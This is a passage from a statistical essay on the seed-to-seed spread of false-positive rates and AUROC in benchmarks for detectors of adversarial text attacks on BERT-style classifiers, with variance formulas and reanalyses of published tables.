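| PRU | imitates common typos | 68.9 ± 12.9 |
| IG | replaces words, using a genetic algorithm to choose them | 60.9 ± 9.1 |
| DeepWordBug | swaps, deletes or replaces characters | 48.8 ± 15.0 |
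| KUL | replaces words with others of similar meaning | 47.0 ± 17.5 |
| TextBugger | swaps, deletes or replaces characters | 32.7 ± 16.4 |
| PWWS | swaps in dictionary synonyms | 28.6 ± 15.4 |
| BAE | uses BERT to generate replacement words | 22.9 ± 20.6 |
| TextFooler | replaces words with others of similar meaning | 18.3 ± 13.2 |
| TF-adjusted | as TextFooler, with stricter similarity limits | 7.9 ± 10.7 |

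The averages range from 8% to 69%, and their standard deviation is about 19 points. Within a single attack, the typical standard deviation is about 15 points (the root mean square of the ± values). Variances add, so the two parts together give

$$\sqrt{19^2+15^2}\approx 24,$$

which matches the published ±24.1. This confirms that the ± values are standard deviations of single measurements and not standard errors. It also means that differences between attacks account for about 60% of the total variance.

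Even the remaining 40% includes differences between datasets as well as seeds, because each row of the table combines up to three datasets. Across both classifiers, LAROUSSE's average FPR is 14.5% on IMDB, 39.8% on AG-News and 42.8% on SST-2. The typical standard deviation between seeds must therefore be below 15 points, though it could be higher for particular combinations of attack and dataset. The ± values for each dataset also reflect more than the effect of the seed, because they combine results from different attacks.

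Colombo and colleagues also claim that LAROUSSE varies less than earlier methods. Its pooled AUROC spread on BERT is consistent with this, since ±5.0 is the smallest in the table of averages. Its FPR spread is not, since ±24.1 is about the same as the ±23.9 of the Mahalanobis distance on logits, and GPT-2 has the smallest spread at ±19.1. A small pooled spread may only mean that a detector handles the nine attacks about equally well or equally badly.

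### The 30-point difference on IMDB

Colombo and colleagues report that the FPR varied by over 30 points across seeds in some cases, such as KUL and PRU on IMDB, and that different clean samples led to different results on all three datasets. Their evidence for the effect of the seed comes from charts that plot individual runs, but they don't list the results for each seed.

A range of 30 points measures the gap between the best and worst runs, so it's larger than the typical difference between two runs. If ten results span exactly 30 points, their standard deviation is between about 7 and 16 points. If the results follow a bell curve, it would be about 10 points, which is still large for a dataset on which LAROUSSE's average FPR is 14.5%.

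The sentence names neither the detector nor the classifier, so it is not entirely clear what the 30 points cover. The caption of the chart that separates the datasets names two detectors but no classifier. If the chart combines BERT and RoBERTa runs, part of the spread could come from the difference between those two classifiers. LAROUSSE's average FPR differs substantially between them on these attacks, falling from 47.0% with BERT to 36.5% with RoBERTa on KUL, and from 68.9% to 55.1% on PRU.

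Even if all 30 points come from the seed, the choice of clean samples may not account for all of them. Colombo and colleagues write that different seeds correspond to different choices of clean samples, but their procedure draws two subsets of the test set, one to attack and one to leave clean. The seed probably controls this draw, so it would also change which texts are attacked.

The threshold for FPR at 90% TPR depends only on the attacked texts. A new sample of attacked texts can therefore change the result even if the clean texts stay the same, as in the example of twenty scores.

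Colombo and colleagues don't make clear whether the attacked texts changed between seeds. They may have kept the texts fixed, since each attack took about 800 tries, which was a good reason not to generate new attacks for every seed. Or they may have attacked a large group of texts once and used each seed to sample from the successful attacks, which would still change the positives.

LAROUSSE has a random component of its own, in its directions, its samples of 32 training texts and its cut points. If a new seed also redraws these, the same text can get a different score. The change should be small. Each cut contributes a number between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the average of 10,000 cuts has a standard error of at most

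$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=0.005.$$

Whether 0.005 matters depends on how many clean texts score that close to the threshold. Their scores may be close together, because a random direction in 768 dimensions captures only about 1/28 of the distance between two points, so most cuts separate similar texts poorly. Chen and colleagues recommend a large number of cuts for data with many dimensions, and used 5,000 even for a two-dimensional illustration. But all texts in a run are scored with the same cuts, so the scores of similar texts tend to rise or fall together and keep their order.

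Neither baseline uses random cuts, so if their FPRs varied between seeds as much as LAROUSSE's did, the cuts could not be the main cause of its variation. On IMDB the pooled standard deviations are almost equal, at 17.5 points for the Mahalanobis distance on last-layer features and 17.3 for LAROUSSE. This is weak evidence that the cuts are not the main cause, because both figures also include the differences between attacks.

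The clean samples are still a likely cause of much of the variation, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the attacked texts. Sampling error also depends on the number of texts in each test, which Colombo and colleagues don't report.

### The smaller errors in an earlier benchmark

Yoo and colleagues also ran each test three times with different seeds and reported much smaller ± values, which are standard errors of the mean. The seed determined which texts they sampled and, for IMDB and AG-News, which 30% of the test set they held out to tune one of the baselines.

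The main table for Scenario 1 has 110 results for TPR at 10% FPR. The standard error is 1 point or less in 80 of them. It is 0.2 points for RDE on IMDB with BERT and the TextFooler attack. The largest standard error is 4.1 points, for RDE without outlier removal on AG-News with RoBERTa and the BAE attack.

A standard error describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is smaller than the spread of the runs behind it. With three runs, the standard deviation is the standard error times $\sqrt3$. The largest error therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of

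$$4.1\times\sqrt3\approx7.1\text{ points},$$

and an error of 1 point corresponds to about 1.7. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the 7 points could be well off in either direction.

The errors tend to be larger where successful attacks are scarce. Yoo and colleagues used up to 2,000 attacks per test on IMDB and AG-News and up to 1,000 on SST-2, with a similar number of clean texts. TextFooler succeeds often enough on IMDB to reach the 2,000 limit. On AG-News, holding out 30% leaves 5,320 items. BAE fools BERT on 14% of the items that BERT classifies correctly, which is enough for a balanced test with about 600 attacks. TF-adjusted fools it on 5%, which is enough for only about 240. If the two attacks succeed about as often against RoBERTa, small samples would help explain why the largest errors are in RoBERTa's AG-News results for these attacks.

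The standard errors are smaller in Scenario 2, where the clean texts include the originals of the attacked ones. The result with the largest error has a standard error of only 0.2 points there. Pairing texts with their attacked versions could reduce the variation a little, but the errors are probably smaller mainly because the three seeds drew many of the same texts.

SST-2, the clearest case, has about 1,800 test sentences. BERT classifies 92.4% of sentences correctly and BAE succeeds on 61% of those, so collecting 1,000 successful attacks takes about 1,770 sentences, nearly the whole test set. Each seed therefore gives almost the same test, which is why four of the five detectors have standard errors of only 0.0 or 0.1 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the same four in Scenario 1. A new set of film reviews could still give a different result.

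Yoo and colleagues also tested PRU, one of the two attacks behind the 30-point difference. Over five trials on IMDB with BERT, RDE's AUROC was 91.0 ± 0.1, and the plain Mahalanobis detector's was 90.2 ± 0.4. If the ± values are standard errors here too, the standard deviations are about 0.2 and 0.9 points. AUROC for this attack varied very little between their trials. They didn't report FPR at 90% TPR for it, so their result doesn't contradict the one from STAKEOUT.

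### Comparing the two sets of errors

The figures "± 24.1" and "± 0.2" measure different kinds of spread, so they don't show that one benchmark is a hundred times noisier than the other. The first is a standard deviation over different attacks, datasets and seeds, and the second is a standard error over three seeds for one attack and one dataset. The papers also use different metrics. Yoo and colleagues report TPR at 10% FPR, and Colombo and colleagues report FPR at 90% TPR.

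The reported spread depends heavily on how it is calculated. In the main table of Yoo and colleagues, RDE has 11 average detection rates on BERT, ranging from 48.0% for BAE on SST-2 to 98.8% for TF-adjusted on IMDB. None of the 11 has a standard error above 1.4 points, but pooling them into one figure, in the style of STAKEOUT, gives 84 ± 18.

If the FPRs from ten seeds span 30 points, their standard deviation is about 10 points, and the standard error of their mean is about $10/\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. In the format used by Yoo and colleagues, the 30-point difference on IMDB would therefore have appeared as an error of about ±3.

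## Why does the false-positive rate swing when the overall ranking score barely moves?

Colombo and colleagues found that AUROC varies much less than FPR at 90% TPR, and that a small change in AUROC can come with a large change in FPR. For LAROUSSE on BERT with the IG attack, for example, AUROC is 90.1 ± 1.3 and FPR is 60.9 ± 9.1 over two datasets and ten seeds. FPR is less stable because it depends on a threshold, which AUROC doesn't use. A small change in a clean sample's score can push it across the threshold and make it a false alarm, while changing AUROC only slightly. The threshold also changes with the attacks in the test, because it is set to detect 90% of them.

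A simple example shows how much each reason matters. Suppose the clean scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversarial scores follow the same curve shifted up by 1.99. A random adversarial score minus a random clean score then has mean 1.99 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the adversarial score is higher 92% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.92, the same as LAROUSSE's average on BERT. A threshold of 0.71 catches 90% of the attacks but also flags 24% of clean samples.

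### The error at a fixed threshold

Keep the threshold at 0.71 for now, and give each clean sample the value 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if it doesn't. The measured FPR is the average of these values, which is also how *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* sets up the error of a proportion. If the true FPR is $p$, a value of 1 occurs with probability $p$ and lies $1-p$ above the mean, and a value of 0 occurs with probability $1-p$ and lies $p$ below it. The variance of a single value is therefore

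$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

Averaging over $n_0$ independent clean samples divides the variance by $n_0$. With a true FPR of 24% and 500 clean samples, the standard deviation of the measured FPR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times0.76}{500}}\approx 1.9\text{ points}.$$

The same formula, with the number of adversarial inputs $n_1$ in place of $n_0$, gives the error of TPR at a fixed threshold. Hsu and Lieli (2021), in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*, state both results and note that the two errors are independent. They also show that using the same data to fit and test the scoring model usually adds a further error. The formulas here assume that the detector was finished before the test.

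### The error from a moving threshold

The threshold for FPR at 90% TPR depends on which attacks are sampled. We can trace the effect on FPR in three steps, using a sample of 500 attacks.

1. At the ideal threshold of 0.71, a sample of 500 attacks rarely has exactly 90% of its scores above the threshold. The share varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/500}$, or 1.3 points.
2. The evaluator shifts the threshold until the share is 90%. How far it has to go depends on the density of adversarial scores at the threshold, $g_1$, which is the share of attacks per unit of score. Here $g_1=0.175$, so making up 1.3 points takes a shift of $0.0134/0.175\approx0.076$.
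3. The shift also changes how many clean samples lie above the threshold. The density of clean scores there is $g_0=0.311$, so a shift of 0.076 changes the FPR by 2.4 points.

In short, an error in TPR turns into an error in FPR after multiplication by $g_0/g_1$. Because the clean and adversarial inputs come from separate draws, their variances add. For a target TPR of $r$,

$$\text{Var}(\text{FPR at TPR }r)\approx\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}+\left(\frac{g_0}{g_1}\right)^2\frac{r(1-r)}{n_1}.$$

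The first term comes from the clean samples and the second from the attacks. In the example, they correspond to standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.4 points, which combine to 3.1. About 60% of the variance therefore comes from the attacks, even though the FPR is measured only on clean samples.

For TPR at a fixed FPR of $\alpha$, the classes swap roles. The clean scores set the threshold, and the ratio turns upside down:

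$$\text{Var}(\text{TPR at FPR }\alpha)\approx\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+\left(\frac{g_1}{g_0}\right)^2\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n_0}.$$

*Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves* (Koopmeiners and Feng, 2011) proves this second formula for medical tests and states that the results for the inverse curve, which gives FPR at a fixed TPR, are nearly identical. The proof assumes large samples, continuous score distributions and a bounded density ratio. The formula also assumes that the threshold comes from the test negatives, since a separate calibration set would add its own error.

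### The error of AUROC

AUROC compares every adversarial input with every clean sample. With 500 of each, there are 250,000 comparisons, but they aren't independent, because each clean sample takes part in 500 of them. If a seed selects a very odd clean text, many of that text's 500 comparisons are wrong.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that allows for this. With $\theta$ for the true AUROC, it is

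$$\text{SE}(\text{AUROC})=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_0\,n_1}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random attacks both score above the same random clean sample, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random attack scores above two random clean samples. If comparisons that share a sample were independent, both would equal $\theta^2$, so $Q_1 - \theta^2$ and $Q_2 - \theta^2$ measure how strongly those comparisons tend to be right or wrong together.

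$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on the shapes of the score distributions, but only slightly once $\theta$ is known. Hanley and McNeil therefore suggest two shortcuts, which are exact for exponential distributions:

$$Q_1=\frac{\theta}{2-\theta},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

For $\theta=0.92$, the shortcut formulas give $Q_1=0.852$ and $Q_2=0.882$, and with 500 samples per class the standard error is 0.9 points. Calculating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ directly for the two bell curves gives 0.864 for both and a standard error of 0.8 points. Hanley and McNeil had noted that their shortcuts slightly overestimate the standard error for bell-shaped scores. With either standard error, AUROC moves between a quarter and a third as much as the FPR.

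The shortcuts are useful when a paper reports an AUROC and the two sample sizes but not the scores. With the scores in hand, an evaluator can avoid assumptions about their shape by using the method of DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It can be written in terms of placement values. The placement value of an attack is the share of clean samples it outscores, and that of a clean sample is the share of attacks that outscore it. AUROC is the average placement value of either class, and its variance is approximately

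$$\frac{s_0^2}{n_0}+\frac{s_1^2}{n_1},$$

where $s_0^2$ and $s_1^2$ are the sample variances of the placement values of the clean samples and the attacks. As *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* notes, this form has a simple structure that shows what determines the error.

The first draw of twenty scores, with its AUROC of 0.95, is small enough to do by hand. Six clean samples have a placement value of 1, three have 0.9 and one has 0.8, which gives $s_0^2=0.005$. Eight attacks have a placement value of 1, one has 0.9 and the attack that scored .35 has 0.6, which gives $s_1^2=0.016$. The standard error is then

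$$\sqrt{\frac{0.005}{10}+\frac{0.016}{10}}\approx0.046,$$

against 0.053 from the Hanley–McNeil shortcuts. The single attack at .35 supplies almost two-thirds of the variance.

DeLong's method can also compare two detectors on the same inputs, because it estimates how correlated their errors are. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out that the method treats each detector as fixed. It therefore accounts for the error from drawing another test sample, but not from rebuilding the detector.

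### The metrics side by side

The table applies these formulas to the two bell curves, with 500 samples per class. Ten draws from a bell curve span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, which gives the last column. All spreads are in percentage points, with AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Metric | True value | SD, both classes redrawn | SD, only clean samples redrawn | Expected range over ten seeds |
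|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| FPR at 90% TPR | 24.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 9 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 76.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 9 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 63.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 13 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 36.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 20 |

With 50 samples per class instead of 500, every standard deviation is about $\sqrt{10}$ times as large. The expected range over ten seeds is then about 30 points for FPR at 90% TPR and about 8 points for AUROC. The formulas are approximate with so few samples, since each clean sample moves the FPR by 2 points.

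If a seed redraws only the clean samples, TPR at 10% FPR varies more than FPR at 90% TPR does, because the clean samples then set the threshold. The effect grows as the allowed FPR shrinks. At 1% FPR, only about five of the 500 clean samples lie above the threshold, and they sit in the thin tail of the clean scores but near the middle of the adversarial ones. The ratio $g_1/g_0$ is 14 there, so a small error in the FPR becomes a large one in the TPR. (With five samples deciding the threshold, the 6.6 is only a rough figure too.)

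The FPR swings more than the AUROC mostly because of clean samples near the threshold. A clean sample's placement value is the fraction of attacks that outscore it, so at the 90% threshold this value is 0.90. Suppose a new seed replaces a clean text just below the threshold with one just above it. The placement value hardly changes, so neither does the AUROC, but the FPR rises by $1/n_0$. Across all clean samples in the example, placement values have a standard deviation of 0.13, while the FPR's underlying values (1 if a sample is flagged, 0 if not) have a standard deviation of 0.43.

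Real improvements also look larger in FPR than in AUROC, so the large swings don't make FPR a proportionately worse measure of quality. In the two-curve example, a gain of one AUROC point, to 0.93, would lower FPR by about three points, from 24% to 21%. Random error is 3.7 times as large for FPR as for AUROC, so FPR is only about a quarter noisier relative to a real difference of this kind. Because of that random error, though, a 3-point FPR improvement from a single draw is much less impressive than it sounds.

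### Scores that form clumps

Real detectors can have a much higher FPR than bell-curve score distributions would give at the same AUROC. Two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.901 would have an FPR of just under 30% at 90% TPR. LAROUSSE has that AUROC against IG on BERT, but its FPR at 90% TPR is 60.9%.

The two averages reveal roughly where the attacks score. At 90% TPR, the threshold lies above the least suspicious tenth of the attacks. Since 60.9% of clean texts also score above it, an attack in that tenth outscores at most 39.1% of clean texts. To bring the overall average up to 90.1%, the other nine-tenths of the attacks have to outscore at least

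$$\frac{0.901-0.1\times0.391}{0.9}\approx96\%$$

of clean texts on average. Most of the attacks are therefore easy to detect, and a minority of a tenth or more look like ordinary text.

A threshold set at 90% TPR can land in the gap between these two groups, where there are few adversarial scores and many clean ones, so the ratio $g_0/g_1$ is large. If the ratio were 7 instead of the 1.8 in the two-curve example, the threshold would contribute 9.4 points to the standard deviation of FPR even with 500 attacks. If the gap contains no attacks, the formula no longer applies and the threshold jumps. This happened on a small scale in the twenty-score example, where lowering one attack's score from .55 to .42 raised the FPR from 10% to 30%.

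A gap between the scores of easy and hard attacks has little effect on AUROC. If hard attacks rise from 9% to 11% of the attacks in the test, AUROC falls by only about a point, because the change affects just 2% of the attacks, which now score above perhaps 30% of clean samples instead of 96%. But FPR at 90% TPR can go from low to very high. Easy attacks now make up 89% of the total, so the threshold has to drop far enough to catch some hard ones.

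### What could produce a 30-point swing

In STAKEOUT, the ten seeds on IMDB span 30 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 9.7 points. The true standard deviation may be lower, because Colombo and colleagues picked out their most extreme cases. Their charts cover about a hundred combinations of attack, dataset, classifier and detector, and about one in a hundred sets of ten draws spans at least 5.2 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 5.8 points would be enough to produce a 30-point span. The table gives the conditions that would produce either standard deviation.

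| What each seed redraws | SD of 9.7 points | SD of 5.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clean texts, with scores of any shape | at most 26 clean texts | at most 74 clean texts |
| Both classes, with scores on two equal bell curves | about 49 texts per class | about 138 texts per class |
| Both classes, with 500 texts in each | $g_0/g_1$ of about 7 | $g_0/g_1$ of about 4 |

The first row is the hardest to reconcile with a benchmark of reasonable size. If the attacks stay the same, so does the threshold, and only the first term of the variance formula remains. That term can't exceed $0.25/n_0$ however the scores are distributed, even if they are clumped, because each clean text is either above the threshold or below it. Colombo and colleagues attribute the swing to the choice of clean samples, but that can be the whole explanation only if the tests were very small.

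Some evidence suggests that at least part of the benchmark used larger tests. At an AUROC of 0.90, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 3 points with 50 texts per class. LAROUSSE's AUROC against IG varies by only 1.3 points on BERT and 1.0 on RoBERTa, even though those figures include the difference between two datasets. If the seeds redrew both classes, the IG tests probably had a few hundred texts per class. But IG failed on IMDB, so this doesn't establish the size of the tests behind the 30-point swing.

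Knowing the number of clean and adversarial texts in each test would rule out at least one row of the table. The AUROCs for the same ten seeds would also help, because they should range over about 8 points if the tests are small, but stay within about 3 points if each test has 500 texts per class and the scores are clumped.

Comparing the thresholds across seeds would show whether the attacks are responsible for the swing. If the threshold is the same for every seed, only the clean texts can have changed the false-positive rate. If the rate falls whenever the threshold rises, the attacks probably account for much of the swing.

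To check for clumps, an evaluator needs the density ratio $g_1/g_0$, which is the slope of the ROC curve at any point. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) estimates the two densities from the change in each class's curve on either side of the threshold. If only the ranking of the inputs is available, it estimates the slope from the ROC curve directly. A slope close to zero at 90% TPR would suggest clumped scores.

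Saved scores would also allow a direct experiment with little extra computation. Detectors such as LAROUSSE score each text separately, so an evaluator could combine ten draws of clean texts with ten draws of attacks to get a hundred results without running new attacks. Comparing results that share the same attacks would show the effect of changing the clean texts, and vice versa.

### Draws that overlap

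The formulas so far assume fresh samples from an unlimited supply. But the samples for different seeds come from the same limited pool of clean texts, so they often overlap. Two samples of 500 texts from a pool of 1,000 share 250 on average. This overlap makes their results more alike than results from fresh data would be.

For any average over $n$ samples from a pool of $N$, such as the FPR at a fixed threshold, the variance splits into two parts:

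$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}_{\text{differs between seeds}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}}_{\text{shared by all seeds}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single sample's value, which is $p(1-p)$ for the FPR. The shared part arises because the pool is also a sample. If its reviews are odder than most, every seed overestimates the FPR, and comparing seeds can't reveal the error. The standard deviation observed across seeds is therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1-n/N}$.

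In the two-curve example with a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points across fresh draws of 500 clean texts, but only 1.4 points across seeds that each draw 500 texts from the same pool of 1,000. With 900 texts per draw, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points across fresh draws and less than 0.5 points across seeds. If each seed uses the whole pool, the results are identical and the apparent error is zero.

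Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, discuss the same problem for cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts. The results from different splits are correlated, so their sample variance is on average the true variance times one minus the correlation. For two draws from the same pool, the correlation is $n/N$, so an evaluator who knows the pool size can correct for it. Zeng and colleagues explain that in ordinary cross-validation the variance cannot be separated from the correlation.

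Reusing the same attacks for every seed is the extreme case of overlap. Suppose ten seeds draw fresh clean texts but share one set of 500 attacks. The measured FPRs have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which suggests a standard error of 0.6 for their mean. But all ten thresholds share the same error from the attacks, which adds 2.4 points of uncertainty to the FPR, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The real standard error is about 2.5 points. Using a hundred seeds would shrink the apparent standard error to 0.2, but the real one would still be about 2.4.

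Overlap between the samples drawn with different seeds makes their results more similar, so it can't explain the 30-point swing in the false-positive rate. If the IMDB draws did overlap, using new reviews for each seed would have produced an even wider range.

### Attacks paired with their originals

The variance formulas assume that clean and attacked texts are drawn separately, so they add the errors of the two classes. Scenario 2 pairs attacked texts with their originals, so the two errors can partly cancel, as they do for AUROC. For example, a batch of oddly worded reviews causes more false alarms at any given threshold, but its attacked versions also raise the threshold needed for 90% TPR, which removes some of those false alarms.

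For $n$ complete pairs, the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})+\left(\frac{g_0}{g_1}\right)^2 r(1-r)-2\,\frac{g_0}{g_1}\,c\right],$$

where $c$ is the probability that both versions of a text score above the threshold, minus the value it would have if the two scores were unrelated, $r\times\text{FPR}$. The largest possible $c$ occurs when the detector flags the attacked version of every original that it flags. In the two-curve example, $c$ is then 0.024, and the standard deviation of FPR falls from 3.1 points to 2.8.

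Pairing can therefore reduce the error in FPR by about a tenth at most. If the attack raised the score of every text by the same amount, pairing would reduce the standard deviation of AUROC from 0.83 points to 0.67, or by a fifth. Real attacks change some scores more than others, and the clean half of a Scenario 2 test includes texts with no successful attack to pair with, so the actual reductions should be smaller. If attacks tended to give the highest scores to the most ordinary texts, $c$ would be negative and pairing would increase the error.

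On SST-2 with BAE attacks, the standard errors of most detectors in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues fell by more than a point between the two scenarios. Pairing could account for perhaps 0.2 points of that drop, and overlap must account for nearly all the rest.

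## What does a seed change, and when does a gap between two detectors exceed seed variation?

Drawing new test samples is only one of the things a new seed can do. Every random step that takes its numbers from the seeded generator changes with it, and an experiment on an adversarial detector can have five such steps:

1. choosing the clean samples for the test;
2. choosing which inputs to attack, or which successful attacks to include;
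3. running the attack, if it has a random component (the IG attack uses a genetic algorithm, which tries random changes and builds on the best ones);
4. training the classifier, which starts from random weights and goes through the training data in a random order;
5. fitting the detector, such as LAROUSSE with its random cuts, or RDE, which Yoo and colleagues fit to a sample of 8,000 training texts to save memory.

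Few papers change all five. Yoo and colleagues generated their attacks in advance and used pre-trained classifiers, so their three seeds changed neither the wording of the attacks nor the classifier. MTK's single seed changes several of these steps at once. A ± value reflects only the steps that changed between runs, so a small one may just mean that the seed controlled very little.

### Separating the effects

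An evaluator can separate these effects by giving each step its own seed and changing one seed at a time. Running every combination of seeds gives more information. Suppose an evaluator trains the classifier three times and tests the detector on the same three draws of test samples each time. The FPRs at 90% TPR, in percent, are:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
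| Training 2 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| Training 3 | 28 | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| Mean | 22 | 24 | 26 | 24 |

We can write the result for training $i$ and draw $j$ as

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean of 24, $a_i$ is the effect of the training, $b_j$ is the effect of the draw, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever those two don't explain. Training 1 has an effect of −6 and draw 1 has an effect of −2, which predicts an FPR of 16%. The actual figure is 17%, so the leftover is 1. Leftovers arise when a particular draw suits one classifier better than another.

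The variances then follow in three steps.

1. The nine squared leftovers add up to 6. Dividing by $(3-1)(3-1)=4$ gives a leftover variance of 1.5.
2. The means for the three trainings (18, 24 and 30) have a variance of 36. Each one averages three results, so the leftovers contribute $1.5/3=0.5$ to it. That leaves 35.5 for the training.
3. The means for the three draws (22, 24 and 26) have a variance of 4. Subtracting 0.5 again leaves 3.5 for the draws.

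The total is 40.5, which is a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and training accounts for 88% of it. (In a real experiment, three trainings and three draws would give only very rough estimates.)

The decomposition also shows how best to spend ten test runs. If the evaluator averages over $R$ trainings, each tested on the same $C$ draws, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{RC}.$$

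With one training and ten draws, the standard error is 6.0 points. With ten trainings, each tested on its own draw, it is $\sqrt{40.5/10}\approx2.0$ points. An evaluator who trained only once to save compute wouldn't notice the larger error. Their ten results would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so they would estimate a standard error of only 0.7 points.

Changing one seed at a time gives nearly the same total variance in this example but counts the leftovers twice. The variance is 5.0 when only the draw changes and 37.0 when only the training changes, which add up to 42.0 instead of 40.5. The difference matters more when the leftovers are large. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) criticises attempts to remove noise from experiments, partly because they ignore such interactions between sources of noise.

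*The FID Lottery* (2026) ran a full grid of this kind for image generators, training one model 25 times and generating ten sets of images from each trained copy. Retraining changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as generating new images did. For a language model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that the variation from training is roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark.

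Those ratios don't carry over to detectors, and they depend on the size of the test, because which samples are drawn matters more in a smaller test. But they fit a wider pattern found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), which modelled the whole benchmarking process and studied five deep-learning tasks. The sampling of data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all had a marked effect on results. Bouthillier and colleagues write that a comparison would ideally repeat the whole process many times, but that this takes so much computation that researchers take shortcuts.

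### Retraining the classifier

Many detectors compute their scores from the classifier's internal features, so retraining the classifier can change the scores even if its accuracy stays the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, measured this effect for out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs of a kind the classifier never saw in training, such as a photograph of a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Some methods, including the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues, are used to detect both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs.

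Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. They then ran seven detectors on each classifier, using equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. In a separate experiment, they kept the classifier fixed and drew 100 sets of 10,000 SVHN images from a pool of about 72,000.

The table shows five of the detectors. KNN measures the distance from an input to the nearest training images in feature space, and LOF compares how crowded that space is around the input and around its neighbours. MSP uses the classifier's highest probability and MaxLogit uses its highest raw class score, so neither uses the features directly. All figures are means and standard deviations in percent.

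| Detector | AUROC, ten trainings | AUROC, 100 redraws | TPR at 5% FPR, ten trainings | TPR at 5% FPR, 100 redraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 76.8 ± 14.9 | 87.8 ± 0.2 | 19.3 ± 19.2 | 46.9 ± 0.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 ± 6.3 | 85.3 ± 0.2 | 26.3 ± 10.9 | 39.9 ± 0.5 |
| LOF (Euclidean) | 83.0 ± 7.0 | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 37.7 ± 12.2 | 59.8 ± 0.5 |
| MSP | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 86.7 ± 0.1 | 25.5 ± 2.2 | 27.3 ± 0.4 |
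| MaxLogit | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 83.9 ± 0.1 | 23.2 ± 3.0 | 22.4 ± 0.4 |

The accuracy of the ten classifiers had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but KNN's AUROC had a standard deviation of 14.9 points. KNN's AUROC differed by 50 points between its best and worst seeds, and it was the highest of the seven detectors on one seed and the lowest on another. A single failed training run can't explain the variation in KNN's detection rates, which span 47 points and have a standard deviation of 19. If nine of the ten rates were equal and the tenth was 47 points away, the standard deviation would be about 14.

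Redrawing the house numbers had almost no effect, mostly because the test was so large. For a detection rate of 46.9% on 10,000 images, the formula for a proportion gives a standard deviation of 0.50 points. Allowing for the limited pool of 72,000 images lowers this to 0.46, close to the 0.45 that Szyc and colleagues report. With 500 images, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. They redrew only the inputs that the detector should flag, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of changing the clean images.

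Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining leaves the boundaries between classes in much the same place but rearranges the features around them. A feature-based detector has to describe each class from about 5,000 training images in a space of about 2,000 dimensions. That would explain why KNN, Mahalanobis and LOF varied more than the two detectors that use only the classifier's output.

Their text experiment fits this explanation less well. They trained BERT eight times on three of the four AG-News topics and used the fourth, science and technology, as the unfamiliar input. Accuracy was 97.5 ± 0.1%. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 78.1 ± 2.6, but this time the output-based detectors varied more, with 71.1 ± 11.8 for MSP and 72.6 ± 7.5 for MaxLogit. Retraining changed the rankings in both experiments, but which type of detector is more stable seems to depend on the model and the data.

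Szyc and colleagues didn't test adversarial inputs, and the size of the effect could differ for those inputs. Their result is still relevant to the text benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, who also used BERT and AG-News. The benchmark's error values come from one trained copy of each classifier, so we can't tell from them whether RDE would do as well on another copy.

### Retraining the detector

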